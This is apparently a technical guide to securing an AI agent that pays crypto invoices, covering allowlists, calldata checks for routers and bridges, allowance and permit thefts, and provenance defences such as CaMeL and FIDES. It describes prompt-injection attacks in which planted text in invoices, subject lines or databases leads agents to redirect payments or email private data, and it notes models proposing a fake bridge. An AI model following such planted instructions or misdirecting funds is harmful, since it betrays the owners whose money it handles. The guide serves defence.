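The agent can still draft a new entry, as long as the person who approves it gets the address from the supplier and not from the draft. Several products and proposals separate drafting from approval. Coinbase requires a specific permission on an API key before software can change a wallet's policies, so the agent can have a key without it. Cobo's lists are fixed once the owner activates the agent's mandate. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens what an agent may do. That test is better than checking whether a change adds or deletes a rule, because deleting a rule that blocks an address also broadens what the agent may do.

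When someone changes a wallet's spending policy, Circle emails a one-time code to the address linked to the agent's session. But Circle warns that an agent with access to that inbox can log in by itself and carry out every wallet operation. A treasury agent that collects invoices by email could easily have that access, so the company running it should link the wallet to a mailbox the agent can't read.

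### Where to enforce the rule

The same rule, to pay only listed suppliers, can run in four places. They differ mainly in what an attacker has to break:

| Where the rule runs | What an attacker needs to get around it | If the attacker steals the agent's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Text that persuades the model to ignore the rule | The rule has no effect |
| Application code | Control of the program, or a payment route that skips the check | The rule has no effect if the credentials include the private key |
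| A wallet provider's policy engine | A login that can change policies, a breach of the provider, or an operation the policy doesn't cover | The policy still applies if the credentials can't change it |
| A smart-contract wallet | The keys that can change its rules, or an error in the rules or the contract | The rules still apply if the stolen key has limited powers |

In all four places, the attacker can also try to get a bad address onto the list by deceiving the people who maintain it.

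A rule in the prompt costs nothing to add, but its effect depends on the model, as the CrAIBench results showed.

Application code applies the rule every time a payment passes through it. Kova's software checks lists of forbidden addresses before lists of permitted ones, so it would refuse an address that appears on both. Such checks work only if the agent can't bypass the software. *Proof-Gated Signing* gives no guarantee if the agent has the signing key and can use the wallet's unguarded route. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues similarly warn that the boundary around their own system can't contain an agent that runs arbitrary Python code.

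A policy engine at the wallet provider moves the check outside the agent's computer. The owner still has to point it at the right part of the transaction. Coinbase's *Policy Engine* has one criterion that compares a transaction's "to" field with a list of addresses. In a USDC payment, that field contains the USDC contract. Listing only the supplier would block the payment, while listing the USDC contract without any further condition would allow payments to anyone. The owner needs another criterion, which checks the function and its arguments, to test the actual recipient. (Calls to routers and bridges can hide recipients more deeply.)

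Coinbase can also sign a bare hash, a 32-byte number with no readable recipient. A transaction signature is a signature on such a hash, so an agent that can get any hash signed might bypass the address rules. Policy rules for hash signing accept no criteria, so the only way to control it through the policy is to reject it altogether.

A smart-contract wallet enforces its rules on the blockchain. There are several ways to give an agent limited powers over one:

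- A session key is a temporary key that the wallet accepts only for certain actions.
- A delegation lets another account act for the owner. In MetaMask's version, contracts called caveat enforcers check each action, for example by limiting its target and function. According to MetaMask's *Caveat enforcers*, if any check fails, the whole transaction is cancelled. The page also warns that the enforcers don't guarantee the final state afterwards.
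- A role module stands between the agent and the wallet. Gnosis Guild makes one for Safe that forwards only the calls a role permits. Its owner, typically a multisig, sets the permissions. Gnosis Guild also documents conditions on a call's arguments, spending allowances and limits on the number of calls.

On-chain rules can be awkward to write. MetaMask recommends its rule for function arguments only for fixed-length types, such as addresses, and calls checking variable-length data "tedious and error-prone". The agent must not have one of the wallet's ordinary owner keys, because that key could let it bypass the module.

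Turning on one of these products doesn't necessarily turn on an allowlist. Kova allows every address if nobody has configured a list, and Cobo permits every destination if the policy leaves out the address condition. Coinbase accepts an operation when no rule targets it. MetaMask says a delegation without enforcers has "infinite and unbounded authority". A Coinbase rule that accepts payments for a whole project can also override a rule that rejects them for one account, so it is worth testing a payment to an unlisted address before funding any of these wallets. Coinbase has a tool that can run this test without signing anything.

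For 40,000 USDC, a provider's policy engine or a smart-contract wallet seems the minimum, since both can still apply the rule after an attacker has taken over the agent. This judgment is based on how the controls are designed, and most of the details above come from the companies' own documentation, which is weak evidence of how reliably the controls work in practice.

### What an allowlist costs

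An allowlist can block honest payments. A supplier that changes wallets won't get paid until someone approves the new address, and a trader may miss a better price on an unreviewed pool. Mao and colleagues note that overly restrictive policies hinder legitimate work, while overly permissive ones allow large unauthorised transactions.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) says that ordinary software can decide whether a payee is on a list or an amount is under a cap. Deciding whether a payee is appropriate takes judgement, so the software may need to refer that question to a person.

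Kova's refusal messages don't name the address or program that caused the refusal, so that an untrusted agent can't use them to work out the policy. *Proof-Gated Signing* gives the agent a specific reason, which helps an honest agent correct its request. A treasury could give the agent a vague message and send the details to the owner.

Circle tells owners to add or remove addresses on its lists by resetting the limits for the relevant chain and then reapplying the rules they want to keep. The custom rules are presumably missing between the two steps, so the owner should pause the agent first.

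A larger allowlist can take a lot of work, as the endowment of ENS, the name service, shows. Its manager, karpatkey, runs it through a role module. *Self Audit*, written for the third update to the endowment's permissions, lists each token beside the contract that may spend it. DAI and USDT, for example, have separate rows for the same SushiSwap contract. Under *Auditing Steps*, reviewers of a later update should first confirm that two deployed copies of the current policy match, then examine every permission that the new version adds, removes or changes.

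Small edits to the rules can have surprising effects. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example about deleting files that also works for payments. Suppose the first rule allows one payment to supplier B, the second allows one payment to supplier A, and the software uses the first rule that fits. The agent can pay A and then B. If someone widens the first rule to cover both suppliers, a payment to A uses up that rule, and the software then refuses to pay B. The agent could also pay A twice, which nobody intended.

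The researchers built checks that look for workflows lost in this way and tested them on 51 rule changes written for the purpose. The checks approved all 21 changes that kept every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. A change can still be unsafe if it keeps every workflow. For example, raising a limit from one payment to two breaks no workflow but allows a second payment.

For a company with a few dozen suppliers, this upkeep seems reasonable compared with the possible loss of 40,000 USDC. The upkeep is much harder for an agent that trades new tokens or buys services through x402, because nobody can review every possible token or seller in advance.

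Such an agent can still use a list for the parts that rarely change. The owner can fix the router and the approved spender, and require that anything the agent buys goes to the owner's wallet. But the agent could use an approved router to buy a worthless token. A token allowlist would prevent this, but it would also prevent the agent from buying new tokens, which may be its whole purpose. The owner can keep those trades in a separate wallet with a small balance, so the agent can't lose more than that balance on them.

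## Routers and bridges: destinations hidden inside calldata

An agent that may call only approved contracts can still pay a stranger, because routers and bridges take the recipient as an argument. Blockaid's *False sense of security* reports that many custody platforms advise institutions to enable swaps on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a set of contracts, by adding its router to the list of approved contracts and allowing every swap destination. Any call to the real router then passes, even if the calldata sends the proceeds to a thief. Blockaid names no victims and sells a product that closes this gap, but anyone can confirm the gap by reading the functions' arguments.

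### Three calls, field by field

A token payment and an allowance look almost identical in calldata:

| Bytes | Payment | Allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | a9059cbb, which selects the function transfer | 095ea7b3, which selects the function approve |
| 5 to 36 | **The recipient**, who gets the tokens now | **The spender**, who may take them later |
| 37 to 68 | The amount | The maximum amount |

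For 40,000 USDC, the last slot ends in 9502f9000, which is 40,000,000,000 in hexadecimal, whether the call makes a payment or grants an allowance. Software that skips the first four bytes can't distinguish the two. An unlimited allowance fills the last slot with the letter f.

A swap has more fields. Suppose the treasury has USDT and needs USDC for the invoice, so it swaps 40,100 USDT for at least 40,000 USDC. One way is to call exactInputSingle, a function on Uniswap's V3 router. An example in Uniswap's documentation fills in its eight fields:

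| Field | Value for this swap | Does it decide who ends up with the money? |
|---|---|---|
| tokenIn | The USDT contract | No, it only says which token leaves |
| tokenOut | The USDC contract | Indirectly: with a fake USDC, the real money goes to whoever supplied the fake token's pool |
| fee | 100, meaning 0.01% | Indirectly: it helps to select the pool, and a pool with little money in it gives a worse price |
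| recipient | The company's own wallet | **Yes, directly** |
| deadline | A few minutes from now | No |
| amountIn | 40,100 USDT | No, it only sets how much leaves |
| amountOutMinimum | 40,000 USDC | Indirectly: if it is too low, other traders can take the difference |
| sqrtPriceLimitX96 | 0, meaning no price limit | No |

Uniswap's example sets the minimum output to zero for simplicity and warns developers not to do so in production. With a minimum of zero, someone who sees the pending swap can push the price against it and profit from the difference, even if the recipient is correct.

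Cyfrin Updraft's *exact input single* explains that the pool first pays the recipient, and the router then takes the input tokens from the user. Both steps happen in one transaction, but the contracts don't require the recipient and the user to be the same address.

The layout depends on the router. Uniswap's later SwapRouter02 has a function of the same name without the deadline field, so every field after the recipient moves up one place. Software that used the old layout would read the amount as a deadline.

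### Batches and calls within calls

If a swap goes through several pools, a related Uniswap function called exactInput replaces the token and fee fields with a single field called "path", which packs the token addresses and fees together without padding. The recipient is the second field in this function instead of the fourth. In an exact-output swap, where the user fixes the amount to receive, the path is in reverse order, so the first token is the one the user gets.

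A router can also run several calls in one transaction. For example, the first call might swap USDC for wrapped ether, a token version of ether, with the router as its recipient. The second call then unwraps it and sends the ether to the user. Uniswap's original V3 router uses an all-zero address to mean the router itself, and later ones use the addresses 1 and 2 as shorthand for the caller and the router. Software that accepts only the company's address as the recipient would reject these legitimate calls. If the software also accepts the shorthand for the router, it has to check where the next call sends the funds.

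The router options in Uniswap's *Interface* also allow a second recipient, through an optional fee on the output that goes to a separate address. An order can therefore pay the correct company address and still send part of the proceeds to a stranger.

Aggregators, services that find routes through many exchanges and bridges, add another layer. Three Sigma's *Introduction to LI.FI* describes a user bridging tokens through LI.FI, an aggregator whose contract consists of modules called facets. The facet for a bridge called Hop forwards the call and its parameters to Hop's contracts. The user's transaction is therefore addressed to LI.FI, and the details that decide where the money goes are inside the calldata.

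Software can check such a transaction by working inwards:

1. Look up the outer contract on that chain in the registry, and use the function definitions stored there.
2. Refuse any function that the entry doesn't permit.
3. Decode the arguments and compare every address with the value it should have.
4. If an argument contains another call, repeat these steps for that call.
5. Encode the decoded values again and check that the result matches the original bytes exactly.

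The definitions have to come from the registry because the four bytes that select a function have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone can write a harmful function with the same four bytes as a familiar one.

The last step catches extra data, which decoders normally ignore. Revoke.cash's *Ekubo Hack* describes a theft in May 2026 in which attackers added data to the end of a normal swap request, causing a router to take other people's tokens. The attackers sent those requests themselves, so checks on the victims' transactions wouldn't have stopped them, but the case shows that bytes outside the expected fields can change what a contract does. Some services add extra bytes for harmless reasons, such as recording which app sent an order, so the owner may have to allow specific exceptions.

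### When a service writes the transaction

Agents often get this calldata from someone else. Under Base's *Uniswap Plugin*, a set of instructions for AI agents, the agent fetches unsigned calldata from Uniswap's API and executes it with a wallet tool called send_calls. This avoids encoding errors by the model. However, if nothing decodes the reply, the agent relies on the service to have written the requested transaction, and on nobody having broken into the service or changed the reply in transit.

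Uniswap's API can prepare even a plain payment. *Create send calldata* shows a request with the sender, recipient, token, amount and chain, and a reply containing a complete transaction. As with any token payment, the software has to decode the transaction's data field to find the recipient.

For a swap, the request in Uniswap's *Create swap calldata* includes an earlier quote, with the two tokens, their amounts, the output recipient, the chain and the permitted slippage (how far the price may move). It is tempting to compare the finished calldata with that quote. But the quote came from the same service, so a match only shows that the service was consistent. The software should compare the calldata with the owner's original request:

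| In the calldata | What to compare it with |
|---|---|
| Recipient of the output | The company's own wallet, or a registered payee if the swap is itself a payment |
| Input and output tokens | The registered token contracts for that chain |
| Minimum output | The least the company will accept, worked out from a separate price source |
| Spender in any approval | The registered router, or the contract that holds allowances for it |
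| Chain, input amount and any ether sent | The original request |

Uniswap's API used to return a swap's output to the wallet that made the swap. Since May 2026 it has accepted an optional recipient for the output, according to Uniswap's *Custom Recipient on Trading API* (2026), while still taking the input tokens from the original wallet. This is useful for payments, and Uniswap tells developers that existing integrations need no changes. The contracts could already pay someone else, but the API now offers the recipient as an ordinary field that a model can fill in. An owner who assumed that the output of API swaps always came back to the wallet should add a check on the recipient.

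Suppose the company swaps 10 ether, an independent source gives a price of 4,000 USDC, and the company accepts 0.5% slippage. The minimum should be

10 × 4,000 × (1 − 0.005) = 39,800 USDC

If the service quotes only 36,000 USDC and applies the same 0.5%, it will set the minimum at 35,820. The slippage setting looks correct, yet the company could get almost 4,000 USDC less than it meant to accept. This is also why a minimum based on the quote didn't protect the trades that Kumar and colleagues tested.

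The spender may differ from the router for a good reason. Some services keep users' allowances in a separate contract, and the Base plugin has its own approval process through a proxy. The software therefore needs a registry entry for the spender as well. If the software can't decode part of a transaction, it should refuse to sign the transaction.

### A bridge transfer in order

A bridge transfer has five parts, and the agent's wallet has no control over the last:

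1. **Source contract.** The wallet calls the bridge's contract on the first chain, usually after granting it an allowance. The contract takes the tokens and locks or burns them.
2. **Destination chain.** An argument gives the second chain, such as 6 for Base on Circle's bridge.
3. **Recipient.** Another argument names who gets the money there. Blockaid points out that Optimism's Standard Bridge accepts any address in this field, and that the same problem affects the bridge aggregator Jumper.
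4. **Message or memo.** Some bridges carry extra data for a contract on the second chain, which may forward the money. On some networks an exchange gives all its customers one deposit address and uses a memo to tell them apart, so changing the memo can credit the payment to someone else.
5. **Release.** The bridge's operators or contracts confirm the deposit, and the second chain creates or releases the tokens. This may take seconds or, for withdrawals from some second-layer networks, about a week.

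Circle's bridge uses 32 bytes for the recipient because some chains have longer addresses than Ethereum. A Base address takes up only the last 20, so software should check that the first 12 are zero and compare the rest with the intended address.

A transfer can go wrong in several ways, and the chance of getting the money back depends on which:

| Failure | What happens to the money | Check before the deposit |
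|---|---|---|
| Fake bridge | The thief who controls the contract takes it | Compare the source contract with the registry, and confirm through the network's official site that it has launched |
| Wrong chain | It arrives on another network, where the supplier may not control the address | Translate the bridge's chain number and compare it with the supplier's entry |
| Wrong recipient | Someone else gets it, or nobody can spend it | Compare the full address, and any memo, with the supplier's entry |
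| Unsupported token | It may stay locked on the first chain because there is nothing to release on the second | Look up the exact token contract and its counterpart in the bridge's published list |

The last failure can happen even with a common token. A bridge that accepts Circle's USDC may not accept an older bridged version, though people would call both USDC. Tokens sent straight to a bridge contract can get stuck too, because a plain transfer has no field for the destination chain or the recipient there.

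### Why a fake bridge looks like a real one

In an honest swap, the wallet loses one token and gains another in the same transaction, so software can flag a swap that returns nothing. This check doesn't work for bridges, because a wallet that deposits 40,000 USDC gets nothing back in the same transaction, whether or not the bridge is genuine. Blocking every transaction that returns nothing would also block every honest bridge transfer.

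Whether a bridge is genuine depends on what its operators do later on another chain, which the deposit transaction can't prove. A fake bridge can copy a real one's function names, website and published code, and even emit the same kind of message after the deposit. Both models in *Proof-Gated Signing* proposed using a fake bridge. Tests of ways to detect one are covered later.

In September 2026 scammers created a fake network as well as a fake bridge. The network copied GIWA, a second-layer network that the South Korean company Dunamu had not yet launched. Protos' *DYORSWAP users tricked into sending 767 ETH to fake bridge contract* reports that DYORSWAP, an exchange that works across several chains, mistook the copy for the real network and added it to its service. Users at 1,335 addresses then sent 767.65 ether, worth about $2 million, to the bridge. The scammers emptied the bridge just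 over 12 hours after deploying it. GIWA's official account denied that the network had launched, but only minutes before the money left.

An agent could easily have made the same mistake, because a real exchange supported the network. The scammers' network used the same software as a genuine one, so users may have seen the expected balance there, and a small test deposit would then have seemed to work. Withdrawing the test money to Ethereum would have been a better check, although scammers waiting for larger deposits might pay back small ones.

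Reports differ on the chain ID, the number that identifies a network to wallet software. According to Protos, DYORSWAP said the fake used GIWA's real ID, 9134. SBS News' *금감원, 기와 체인 사칭 등 '가짜 체인 사기'에 소비자경보 '주의' 발령*, a Korean report on a warning from the country's financial regulator, gives the official ID as 91342 and says the fake one resembled it. If the regulator is right, comparing the whole number would have exposed the fake. But the operators of a fake network can copy a real ID exactly, so a match would have been weak evidence that the network was genuine.

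전's *두나무 '기와' 사칭 가짜 블록체인 사기 발생…금감원 소비자경보* reports that the scammers also imitated the network's RPC address, the server address through which wallets read balances and send transactions. An agent that used the fake address to check whether its money had arrived would have received its answer from the scammers. The regulator said that any bridge claiming to support an unreleased network is a fraud, and told investors to rely only on official announcements.

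DYORSWAP offered a 40% refund to users who had sent less than 5 ether and promised to consider larger losses case by case. It said it had paid out more than 200 ether. That is about a quarter of what users sent, which is more than is usual in these cases.

### Allowances that outlast the payment

Correct calldata can also leave a wallet exposed after the payment is over. If an agent grants a router an allowance of *A*, and the wallet's balance of that token at time *t* is *B*(*t*), the most that a flaw in the router can take at that moment is

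min(*A*, *B*(*t*))

An exact allowance of 40,000 USDC falls to zero once the bridge takes that amount. An unlimited allowance leaves the wallet's whole USDC balance exposed, including money that arrives months later.

Thieves exploit these allowances through contracts that let callers choose the contract's next call. An aggregator has to call many exchanges, so its contract may accept the address and calldata of the next call as arguments. If it doesn't check them, an attacker can make it call a token contract instead of an exchange. Because the victim has already approved the aggregator's contract as a spender, the token contract lets it transfer the victim's tokens to the attacker without a new signature. *Approve Once, Regret Forever*, a peer-reviewed study from 2025, calls the problem widespread among approved applications.

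LI.FI users lost money this way in July 2024. LI.FI normally checked such calls against a list of approved contracts and functions, but a newly added facet lacked the check. LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July* puts the loss at about $11.6 million from 153 wallets and attributes it to a mistake during deployment. Only wallets with unlimited allowances lost money. Three Sigma puts the loss at nearly $9 million and notes an almost identical attack on LI.FI in 2022. Users had approved a contract to which LI.FI could add code without changing its address, so their old approvals also covered the new code.

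The largest of the 2026 cases here began on 25 January with SwapNet, an aggregator available through the trading app Matcha Meta. BlockSec's *$17M Closed-Source Smart Contract Exploit* (2026) found that SwapNet's contract accepted a token's address in place of the address of an exchange's router or pool. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* reports that 18 users lost $13.43 million, about $13.34 million of it from one user.

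Revoke.cash's *SwapNet Hack* explains that, by default, Matcha Meta sent approvals through a separate contract that let an aggregator use them for only one trade. The victims had turned this off and approved SwapNet directly. The first theft came 12 Base blocks, or about 24 seconds, after the large user's approval. Matcha Meta thinks the attacker had been waiting for a large enough balance. An agent that plans to revoke a router's allowance later could be too late. Unused exact allowances were also at risk, so it is safer to put the approval and the swap or deposit in one batch, where both happen or neither does.

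Matcha Meta has since removed the option to turn the protection off. It also explains that news reports gave the loss as $16.8 million because they included a separate theft that day from Aperture Finance, which manages trading positions for users. BlockSec found that Aperture's contract seemed to check who received the spending permission, but not which contract it called next. It compared the change in balance with an expected amount, but the attacker could set that amount. Both projects' contracts were closed-source, so users and outside reviewers couldn't easily have found the flaws beforehand.

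The Ekubo theft in May was smaller, at about $1.42 million. Ekubo, an exchange, hadn't paid for an audit of the routers involved because it considered them low risk. Nobody can change those routers, so according to Revoke.cash they remain dangerous to anyone who hasn't revoked an old approval. Ekubo has proposed a standard for expiring allowances, which would help with forgotten approvals but wouldn't have saved the SwapNet user who lost everything within a minute.

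In all these cases the approved contract was genuine, so a registry would have listed it and the approval's calldata would have decoded correctly. The best protection is therefore to keep the allowance small and short-lived.

### Permits: approvals without a transaction

A permit is a signed message that grants an allowance. The owner signs the spender's address, the maximum amount, a sequence number, a deadline, the token contract and the chain. Anyone with the signature can then submit it to the token contract, which records the allowance. USDC supports permits, which let a user approve a spender without paying a network fee.

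To grant a permit, the agent's wallet signs a message instead of sending a transaction, so a policy that checks only transactions can't block it. Permits use a structured format called typed messages, and Blockaid describes custody platforms where a general rule allows these. A request can look harmless while its fields give a stranger unlimited access to the wallet's USDC, so the person or program approving it has to read those fields as carefully as calldata.

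Thieves seem to have used permits to steal from users of a service called Revenue in October 2026. Whale Alert's *Malicious USDG permit approvals used to drain Revenue users' wallets* (2026) summarises a report from the security firm Salus. The attackers obtained signatures for unlimited spending of the dollar token USDG, then used them to take the tokens in a single transaction. The summary doesn't include the amount taken or how the attackers got the signatures, so it is good evidence only for the method.

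Unused permits are harder to find and cancel than ordinary allowances. They don't appear on the blockchain until someone submits them, so a scan of the wallet's allowances won't find them. Setting the allowance to zero doesn't cancel a permit, because the permit can set it again. The owner has to use up the permit's sequence number or wait for its deadline, which a careless signer may have set years ahead.

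An agent that needs no permits should have a wallet that refuses to sign them. Other agents must sign permits or similar messages. For example, x402 payments in USDC normally use a related signed message that names a recipient and an exact amount. The wallet can allow that type for small purchases and reject all permits. Alternatively, it can accept a permit only if the token, chain and spender are in the registry, the amount is exact and the deadline is a few minutes away. It should also refuse to sign bare hashes, since a hash could conceal a permit.

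### A rule for every field in the invoice payment

On the direct route, the 40,000 USDC payment needs two calls. Software can apply these rules before asking the wallet to sign:

| Call | Field | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Contract called | The registered USDC contract on Ethereum |
| Approval | Spender | The registered TokenMessengerV2 contract on Ethereum |
| Approval | Maximum amount | Exactly 40,000,000,000 units |
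| Bridge | Contract called | The same TokenMessengerV2 contract |
| Bridge | Function | depositForBurn, and not the version that carries a message for another contract |
| Bridge | Amount | Exactly 40,000,000,000 units |
| Bridge | Destination chain | 6, the bridge's number for Base |
| Bridge | Mint recipient | Twelve zero bytes, then the supplier's registered address on Base |
| Bridge | Token to burn | The registered USDC contract on Ethereum |
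| Bridge | Destination caller | Zero, so that anyone can complete the transfer |
| Bridge | Maximum fee | A small cap, because the fee comes out of what the supplier receives |
| Both | Ether sent with the call | Zero |
| The whole request | Anything else | No further calls, no extra bytes and no signed messages |

If the company wants the supplier to receive the full 40,000 after fees, the software should add the maximum fee to the amount in both calls.

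These rules are strict enough that the software can build both calls itself from the registry and compare them byte for byte with what the agent or a quote service proposes. The only remaining choice is the transfer speed, which affects the fee but not the destination.

If the treasury has to swap USDT first, the router, the spender and both tokens must be in the registry. The output must go to the company's own wallet, nobody may take a share of it, and the minimum output must cover the invoice and any bridge fee. The treasury should approve the router for exactly the amount of USDT in that swap.

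After the deposit, the software should confirm that the bridge's USDC allowance is back to zero and use a Base server it already trusts to check that the money has reached the supplier's address. If the money is late, the agent shouldn't pay again until it has traced the first transfer, because a second deposit would burn another 40,000 USDC.

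## Keeping untrusted text from setting the recipient

Comparing a payment with the registry works only if the registry already has the correct address. In some designs, the agent's software records where each value came from (its provenance) and refuses a payment if the recipient came from an unapproved source, such as an invoice. This check works even if the software doesn't know the supplier's correct address.

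In a banking test in *PROVISO* (2026), a user asked an agent to make an extra Spotify payment after a price rise. Text in a transaction's subject line named a different account, and the agent proposed redirecting a scheduled payment to it. A second model acting as a guard allowed the change. A provenance rule would have blocked it because the account number came from a subject line, without depending on how the text was worded.

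### CaMeL, step by step

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a detailed account of it. If the owner asked a CaMeL agent to pay an invoice, it would work like this:

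1. **Plan.** The planning model sees the owner's request and the list of tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might open the invoice, extract the details and send one payment.
2. **Run.** Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the invoice in a variable that the planning model never reads.
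3. **Extract.** The second model reads the invoice and returns the requested fields. It has no tools.
4. **Label.** The interpreter attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is an ordinary function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the whole treasury elsewhere. The planning model has already written a program with one payment, so the instruction can't add another. But it might still cause the second model to return a false address.

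Splitting the models doesn't prevent untrusted text from setting the recipient. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) warns that such designs don't necessarily protect the data passing through a plan. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), an agent takes the recipient's address from an untrusted email. Text planted in the email can't change the subject or body of the agent's message, but the address is still labeled untrusted, and only a policy that checks this label protects the address.

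A forged invoice can work without hidden instructions, so most of the protection for payments comes from the policy in step 5, which someone has to write. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example policy that refuses a transfer if either the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source.

Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that task completion fell by up to 30% in the 2025 tests of CaMeL and of FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. Those tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks.

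Nikolaou and colleagues later ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking. They also tested their own extension, which checks the plan before any tool runs. Six banking tasks were blocked by both systems. A better planning model would probably fix some of the failures caused by bad plans, but it can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

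CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read a database containing a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the resulting text into a message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed private data to the attacker.

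On their benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and data through separate channels. The researchers turned off CaMeL's policies for these tests, so the figures don't measure the effect of a rule about recipients. Such a rule might not have helped, because if one agent reads the invoice and tells another to pay a certain address, the second may record the address as coming from its user.

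### FIDES and the case for outside enforcement

CaMeL's planning model can't read a document and then change its plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which is less restrictive. FIDES labels each value trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. It normally hides untrusted values in variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner may read one. After that, everything the planner writes is untrusted, and the policy can stop it from making payments.

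FIDES also lets the planner learn about a document without reading it. The planner can ask a model that has no tools a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker might reverse the answer but can't put an address in it.

With GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues got these results:

| Agent | Banking tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, all kinds of task |
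|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 98.8% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 65.0% | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 52.5% | 0 |

The zeros are encouraging, but the test set-up partly explains them. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company has to label fields before seeing the attacks. They also say that their policies didn't check tool arguments. The policies mainly tested whether the agent had decided to act before reading anything untrusted, so an agent could pass that test and still take the recipient from an invoice. FIDES can enforce a separate rule for the recipient, but these results don't show how well such a rule works or how many more tasks it would block.

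*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, the University of California San Diego, NVIDIA and elsewhere, makes the general case for such designs without building a new one. It argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce the rules outside it. The paper recommends three measures:

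- separating instructions from data
- giving the agent only the permissions its task needs, under a policy that someone can formally verify
- tracking how information moves through the system

CaMeL and FIDES cover parts of this list. As evidence, the paper analyses eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and finds that all of them violated the principle of secure information flow. This judgement was made after the attacks, so it is weaker evidence than a test of a working defence.

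The paper also describes several unsolved problems. When a model reads several sources at once, its output has to inherit all their labels, so eventually everything is labelled untrusted. Translating an owner's wishes into a formal policy is also unsolved, though it seems easier for a rule about payment recipients than for "do not share sensitive data". Even if instructions were perfectly separated from data, tool arguments could still be based on false information.

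### The 40,000 USDC invoice under a provenance policy

Suppose the owner asks the treasury agent to pay a particular purchase order. The policy could give each argument its own approved source:

| Argument | Approved source | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ID | The purchase order | The order is open and unpaid |
| Recipient address and chain | The registry entry for that ID | None from the invoice, except to raise an alarm if it differs |
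| Token | The registry | The order specifies USDC |
| Amount | The invoice | It matches the order and is within the supplier's limit |
| Reference | The invoice | The software treats it as plain text and limits its length |

The tool-less model extracts the amount and the reference from the invoice, and both keep an untrusted label. Ordinary software takes the supplier's ID from the order and looks up the address in the registry. The policy allows the payment because the recipient came only from the registry. If the plan had used the address on the invoice, the policy would have blocked the payment, even if that address was correct.

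This is looser than the rule from Nikolaou and colleagues, which would block any payment whose amount came from an invoice. Here the limit and the match with the order protect the amount instead.

The address must not pass through a model that has also read the invoice. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), which gives each argument a separate contract, uses this rule when values are combined:

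trust(combined value) = min(trust(first value), trust(second value))

If a model reads the registry entry and the invoice together and writes out the address, that address is untrusted even if all 40 digits are correct. The plan should therefore refer to the stored address by a variable name. An address with no traceable source should also fail the check, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats such values as adversarial.

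Taking the supplier's ID from the order matters as much as taking the address from the registry. If the ID came from the invoice, whoever wrote the invoice could direct the payment to any registered supplier. The resulting address would be what *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) calls "trusted-but-unauthorized", because it comes from an acceptable source but isn't the one the user authorised. The paper proposes comparing each sensitive argument with the user's request as well as checking its source.

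An invoice can also influence the recipient through a branch in the plan. For example, a plan might pay the second of a supplier's two registered addresses if the invoice is marked urgent. Both addresses are trusted, but the invoice's author chooses between them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of agent defences, concludes that labels that track data but not such branches aren't enough for every plan. The simplest fix is to have the purchase order specify one address.

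### When only a document has the address

Some tasks need an address from an untrusted document. For example, a new supplier isn't in the registry, and its first invoice may be the only place its address appears. A strict rule against taking recipients from untrusted text blocks that payment even when the invoice is genuine. Costa and colleagues found the same problem in AgentDojo, where many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocked most of these tasks by design.

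The agent can ask its owner to approve a single payment or to mark a piece of data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that can do both and plans around the policy to avoid needless questions. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action. Asking fewer questions should reduce the fatigue that leads people to approve requests without reading them.

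Endorsement reduces approval requests most when one document leads to many actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the owner can endorse it once instead of approving ten calls. But endorsing a whole invoice would make its payment address trusted along with its amount. The owner could more safely approve only the address, for that supplier alone, after confirming it through another channel. The experiments assumed that the person would stop every attack, so they don't measure how often someone would approve a thief's address.

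**A limit of 1,000 USDC for each unverified payee**, with a daily limit for all of them combined, would keep losses small. It would suit x402 purchases but would block payment of a new supplier's 40,000 USDC invoice.

**Allowing only registered names.** The document may name the supplier, but the address must come from the registry. This works for repeat payments, but a new supplier has to wait while the company completes the checks for adding a payee. The rule leaves that problem largely unsolved, though the delay seems worth it for a large payment.

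**One option is to trust the document the owner named.** Under *ToolFence* (2026), asking an agent to pay a bill authorises the amount and recipient stated in that bill. An address planted elsewhere should be rejected, and legitimate first payments to a new recipient can go ahead. But a forged bill would also pass if the owner asked the agent to pay it. ToolFence also relies on a model to make this judgement, so its decisions are less predictable than a fixed rule's.

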